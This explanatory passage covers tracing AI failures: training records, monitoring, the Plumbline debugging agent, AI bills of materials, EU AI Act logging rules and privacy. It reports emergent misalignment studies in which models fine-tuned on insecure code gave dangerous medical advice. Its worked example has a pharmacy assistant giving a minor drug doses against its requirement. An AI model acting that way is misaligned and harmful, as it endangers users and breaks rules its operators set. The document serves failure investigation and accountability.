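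The length of training can also cause a failure. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment yet. Further training on the same data produced the misalignment. An engineer could prevent the failure by training for fewer steps, without knowing which examples were responsible.

Even a correctly identified dataset may be only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning may bring out a persona that the model learned in pretraining, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The fine-tuning data explains why one copy of a model failed and another did not, but how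 it failed depends partly on what both copies had already learned.

Developers of commercial models usually change several datasets, rewards and settings between releases, and they rarely have a control model that differs in only one of them. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a single reward, but Anthropic could not determine even which stage of training Mythos 5's biased reasoning originated in.

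## What records make an AI failure traceable?

To trace an AI failure, an investigator needs a record that connects the bad answer to the exact model, prompt and settings that produced it. A second record should connect that model to its training data and rewards. Developers who make these records while building the system don't have to infer the links after a failure. Requirements traceability began with such links.

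### Following one requirement through a system

Suppose a chain of pharmacies runs a chat assistant, and one of its requirements is "do not give drug doses to minors". This has to be precise enough to test. A parent who asks about a six-year-old's medicine is an adult, for example, so the pharmacy decides that the requirement covers users who say or imply that they are under 18. The developers then record these links:

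| Artifact | Link to the requirement | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | `dose-refusals` version 3, 400 conversations that teach the model to send minors to a pharmacist | Same purpose, but the effect may differ |
| Reward | `minor-dose` version 2, a penalty for responses that give a minor a dose | Same purpose, but the effect may differ |
| System prompt | Line 14 of version 12, "If the user may be under 18, do not give doses" | Line still applies, but the new model may not follow it |
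| Evaluation | `minor-dose-test` version 5, 300 questions | Questions still apply, but somebody has to run them again |
| Release | Assistant 7, which gave a dose in 2 of the 300 tests | New release needs its own entry and result |

Links that record a purpose stay valid after retraining, but those that record an effect, such as a test result or a training data attribution score, apply only to the model on which developers measured it. Retraining can change any of the weights, so developers have to measure every effect again even if they changed only one dataset. Software engineers also rerun tests after a change, but code they didn't touch usually behaves as before.

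Now suppose that assistant 8 tells a 15-year-old how many painkillers to take, and her father complains. He includes the conversation's number, which leads to this record:

```
conversation 4407, 12 March, 16:05
  release       assistant 8
    model       training run 311, weights 9f2c...
      data      dose-refusals v4, general-chat v9, web-text v2
      rewards   minor-dose v2, helpfulness v6
    prompt      v12
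    settings    v88
```

Engineers run the 300 questions on assistant 8, and it gives a dose in response to 15 of them. The prompt and the rewards are the same as in assistant 7, but `dose-refusals` has changed from version 3 to version 4. Between the two versions, somebody deleted 60 conversations that looked like duplicates. The deletion is a plausible cause, but chance differences between training runs might also explain the result. To test it, the developers would have to retrain the model with version 3, preferably several times.

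The table of requirements might not have led the developers to the cause, because it lists only artifacts that somebody created or chose for this requirement. In experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code gave dangerous medical advice. Nobody would link a dataset of code to a requirement about drug doses, so they also need the full list of datasets used in run 311.

*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends much the same records, including a log of the system's use, a unique identifier for each dataset, and a run identifier that lets engineers reconstruct how they produced the model.

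### Version records and warning signs

Many companies keep version records but don't connect them with the measurements that reveal a failure. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build, run or manage machine learning systems at six organisations, including banks and online shops.

The teams kept versions of their code, settings and schemas (descriptions of what each data table contains). Most also tracked their models' predictions, such as how often a model answered "yes". But when that figure jumped, they usually had to work out by hand what had changed. One participant said they of course tracked the version, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with the jump.

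Tracing failures by hand could be slow. One team spent two busy weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a configuration change in the way it loaded source data. Another took a few months to discover that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Two of the seven groups had automatically generated graphs of how data moved from table to table, and one of them used its graph to find the filter that had shrunk its sample. Such a graph is a set of trace links that the data-processing software creates as a by-product.

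The missing comparison is not hard to calculate. The pharmacy could list every change beside the number of complaints per 10,000 conversations:

| Change | Date | Complaints, week before | Complaints, week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt version 12 | 2 March | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Assistant 8 | 9 March | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Settings version 88 | 10 March | 3.6 | 7.5 |

This makes the prompt an unlikely cause, but the new release and the new settings arrived a day apart, so either could be responsible. Engineers would have to undo one of them to narrow it down. A company that makes dozens of changes a day would have many more possible causes to check, and complaints also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the software. One team in the focus groups reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together.

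Leest and colleagues relied on what people told them and didn't inspect the teams' dashboards or incident records. Their examples mostly concern models that make predictions from tables of data, so chatbot developers may work differently. Still, Anthropic described the same gap in 2025, when it had no clear way to connect complaints about Claude to its recent changes.

### From a failed training run to a line of code

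Amazon has a system that uses recorded data to find causes, though it mostly starts from failed training runs and tests instead of complaints. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such runs are hard to diagnose. A fault can appear far from its cause, and some faults are silent, meaning training continues normally and the loss keeps falling. The paper cites a study of another company's platform, where diagnosing the failures that engineers escalated took 34.7 hours on average.

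One silent fault was in code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model for further training. The code swapped the rows and columns of some square tables of weights, which kept their shape, so no error appeared. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell, and the run passed the tests for stable training. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the training software left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not learning when to stop. A user might have complained of rambling answers, but that would hardly suggest a fault in how the software selected tokens for the loss.

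Plumbline finds such faults by comparing each part of training with a reference that doesn't come from the software under test. For a single training step, it compares the gradients g from that software with the gradients g_ref from the model's published code:

```
error = |g − g_ref| / |g_ref|
```

The check fails if the error is more than four times the normal noise, which the researchers measure by repeating the same run and by changing the numerical precision. In their tests, the error was at most 3.44 times the noise in healthy runs and at least 4.35 times the noise in steps that failed because of a known fault.

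When a run or a check fails, a coding agent searches for the cause level by level:

1. It reads what the failed job recorded on every processor and forms a hypothesis.
2. It identifies which processors failed and in which phase of training.
3. It reruns checks on a small scale to find the component at fault.
4. It reads that component's code and may run a single operation on an ordinary processor, to find the faulty operation and then the line of code.
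5. It reruns the original job with one change to confirm the cause or the repair.

At each level, the agent chooses the test that takes the fewest resources and could disprove its hypothesis. A human reviewer approves the agent's plans and confirms each problem it finds.

In one case, a training run on eight machines ran out of memory. Training had worked with texts of a few hundred tokens but failed with texts of up to 4,914. The job's records showed that each processor in the last stage had requested a single block of hundreds of gigabytes, but not which operation was responsible. The agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. It then found an operation in the code whose memory use grew faster than the length of the text. A formula based on that operation matched all 16 recorded memory requests exactly.

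In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in tests of five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. The agent traced 50 of the 61 to the code. In 27 cases, the cause was in other software that the framework depended on. Comparing individual parts of training with a reference first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed the whole-run tests.

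Wen and colleagues are reporting on their own system, Plumbline, and nobody knows how many faults it missed. Plumbline also needs a trustworthy reference, so it could not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no suitable published code. More importantly for incident reports, it checks only whether the software trained the model as intended, so it would find nothing wrong if the pharmacy's developers deleted 60 useful conversations on purpose.

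### Versions, signatures and bills of materials

A version record usually identifies a dataset or model by its hash. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so an investigator who has the file can confirm that it is the one the developers used. But nobody can recreate a deleted file from its hash, a problem the BehaviorTrace experiment had with its training logs. Developers who want to investigate failures later have to keep the files as well.

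A signed provenance record adds a digital signature to a statement such as "training run 311 used these datasets and produced weights with hash 9f2c". Anyone with the developer's public key can check that the statement came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. Someone who downloads the model can at least compare its hash with the signed one, but a customer of an online chatbot can't, because they never receive the weights.

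An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a list of what an AI system contains, including models, datasets and other software. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find out, for example, which of their products contain a faulty library. There are two main formats. One is CycloneDX, the subject of OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (OWASP is a non-profit security organisation). Part of an entry for the pharmacy's model might look like this:

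```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
"name": "pharmacy-assistant",
"version": "8",
"modelCard": {
  "modelParameters": { "datasets": [ { "ref": "dose-refusals-v4" } ] },
  "considerations": { "technicalLimitations": [ "May misjudge a user's age" ] }
}
```

The other format is SPDX, whose trace links can record that a model was "trainedOn" one dataset and "testedOn" another. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how volunteers and companies developed the AI part of SPDX and tested it in industry, where it could generate parts of a model's documentation. The paper calls CycloneDX a credible alternative.

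These records answer different questions after an incident:

| Record | Question it can answer | Question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and model versions | Did assistant 8 train on the same conversations as assistant 7? | Did the deleted conversations cause the failure? |
| Signed provenance record | Who stated that run 311 produced these weights? | Is the statement true and complete? |
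| Bill of materials | Which other products use this model or dataset? | What did the user ask, and which settings applied? |
| Conversation log | What did the user ask, and which release answered? | Why did the model give that answer? |

A bill of materials is therefore more useful for forward tracing, once the investigator suspects a particular component. If `dose-refusals` version 4 is faulty, the pharmacy can look up every other assistant trained on it.

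An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) helps trace a failure only if somebody has filled in the relevant fields. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 AIBOMs generated from models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files were in the correct format but only moderately complete. The required fields were consistently present, but those on intended use, technical limitations and safety risks were often empty or thin. Tools such as the OWASP GenAI Security Project's generator draw on a model's public page, so they can't add what its developers never published. The study measured only whether a field had content, not the quality of that content.

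Red Hat Research Quarterly points out that most users cannot verify that an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) matches what the developer shipped.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. Its rules for general-purpose models already apply and, as Ezell and colleagues note, require documentation of training methods, training data and evaluation results. The rules for high-risk systems require logs, but do not take effect until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The pharmacy's assistant might count as high-risk, depending on its exact purpose, but an ordinary shop's returns assistant probably would not.

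*Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system. The article sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide which events are relevant, so a log could comply without including the version of the system prompt.

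The technical documentation required for high-risk systems is closer to the pharmacy's table. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, what the system is designed to optimise for, and changes over its lifetime. It also lists signed and dated test reports and, where relevant, the provenance of the training data. But an investigator can't find a faulty example by searching a description of the data.

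The two kinds of record also have very different retention periods. Providers must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. The minimum for logs is only six months, though the system's purpose can require longer and data protection law can change the minimum. The same minimum applies to companies that use a high-risk system, according to datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. If a rejected job applicant complains after a year, the log of the decision may be gone, although the documentation should still exist.

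The July 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems also changed some of them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), smaller companies can submit simplified documentation. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to keep any data and documents it needs to assess whether they comply, but an order that arrives after a complaint can't bring back logs the company has already deleted.

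Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Storage, trade secrets and privacy

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. If the pharmacy's assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and each takes up 10 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to 365 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Logs of AI agents can be far longer than chats, because they may include every web page and program output the agent received. A saved model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, so a hundred checkpoints take up 6.4 terabytes, and several times that if engineers want to resume training from them. Storing the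 checkpoints is still a minor expense for a company that can afford to train such a model.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle for outside investigators. A list of datasets, rewards and system prompts would help a competitor as well as an investigator. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work with a model on site or through a special interface, so that sensitive material doesn't have to leave the company. The public may learn little from such an investigation. For example, when the AI Office publishes a decision under the July amendment, it must consider companies' interest in confidentiality.

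Privacy conflicts most directly with tracing. A conversation with a pharmacy may reveal someone's age, illnesses and medicines, which may be the very details an investigator needs. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from reading many of the conversations that might have helped them reproduce the faults in Claude.

Developers also delete conversations. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its usage policies. If a fault takes a month to find, as one of Anthropic's did, the earliest evidence of it could already be deleted. Anthropic and OpenAI also agree to store nothing for some business customers, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

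One compromise is for engineers to examine the conversations that users choose to report, without reading everyone else's. People who report a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier so that staff can find the right logs, and Anthropic encourages people to report bad answers from within its products. But this doesn't help when users don't notice the failure, as can happen when an AI gives them a wrong dose.

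Another compromise is to keep version records longer than the conversations. The pharmacy's record of conversation 4407 contains a time and a list of versions, but nothing the girl wrote. If the pharmacy deleted the text of conversations after 30 days and kept records like this for several years, engineers could still count complaints by release or setting, but they could not reread a conversation or repeat it on another version of the model.

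Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs longer where failures are more likely or more harmful, such as when an agent helps people with financial decisions. By that reasoning, the pharmacy should keep its conversations about medicines the longest, though customers may have the most reason to want those deleted.
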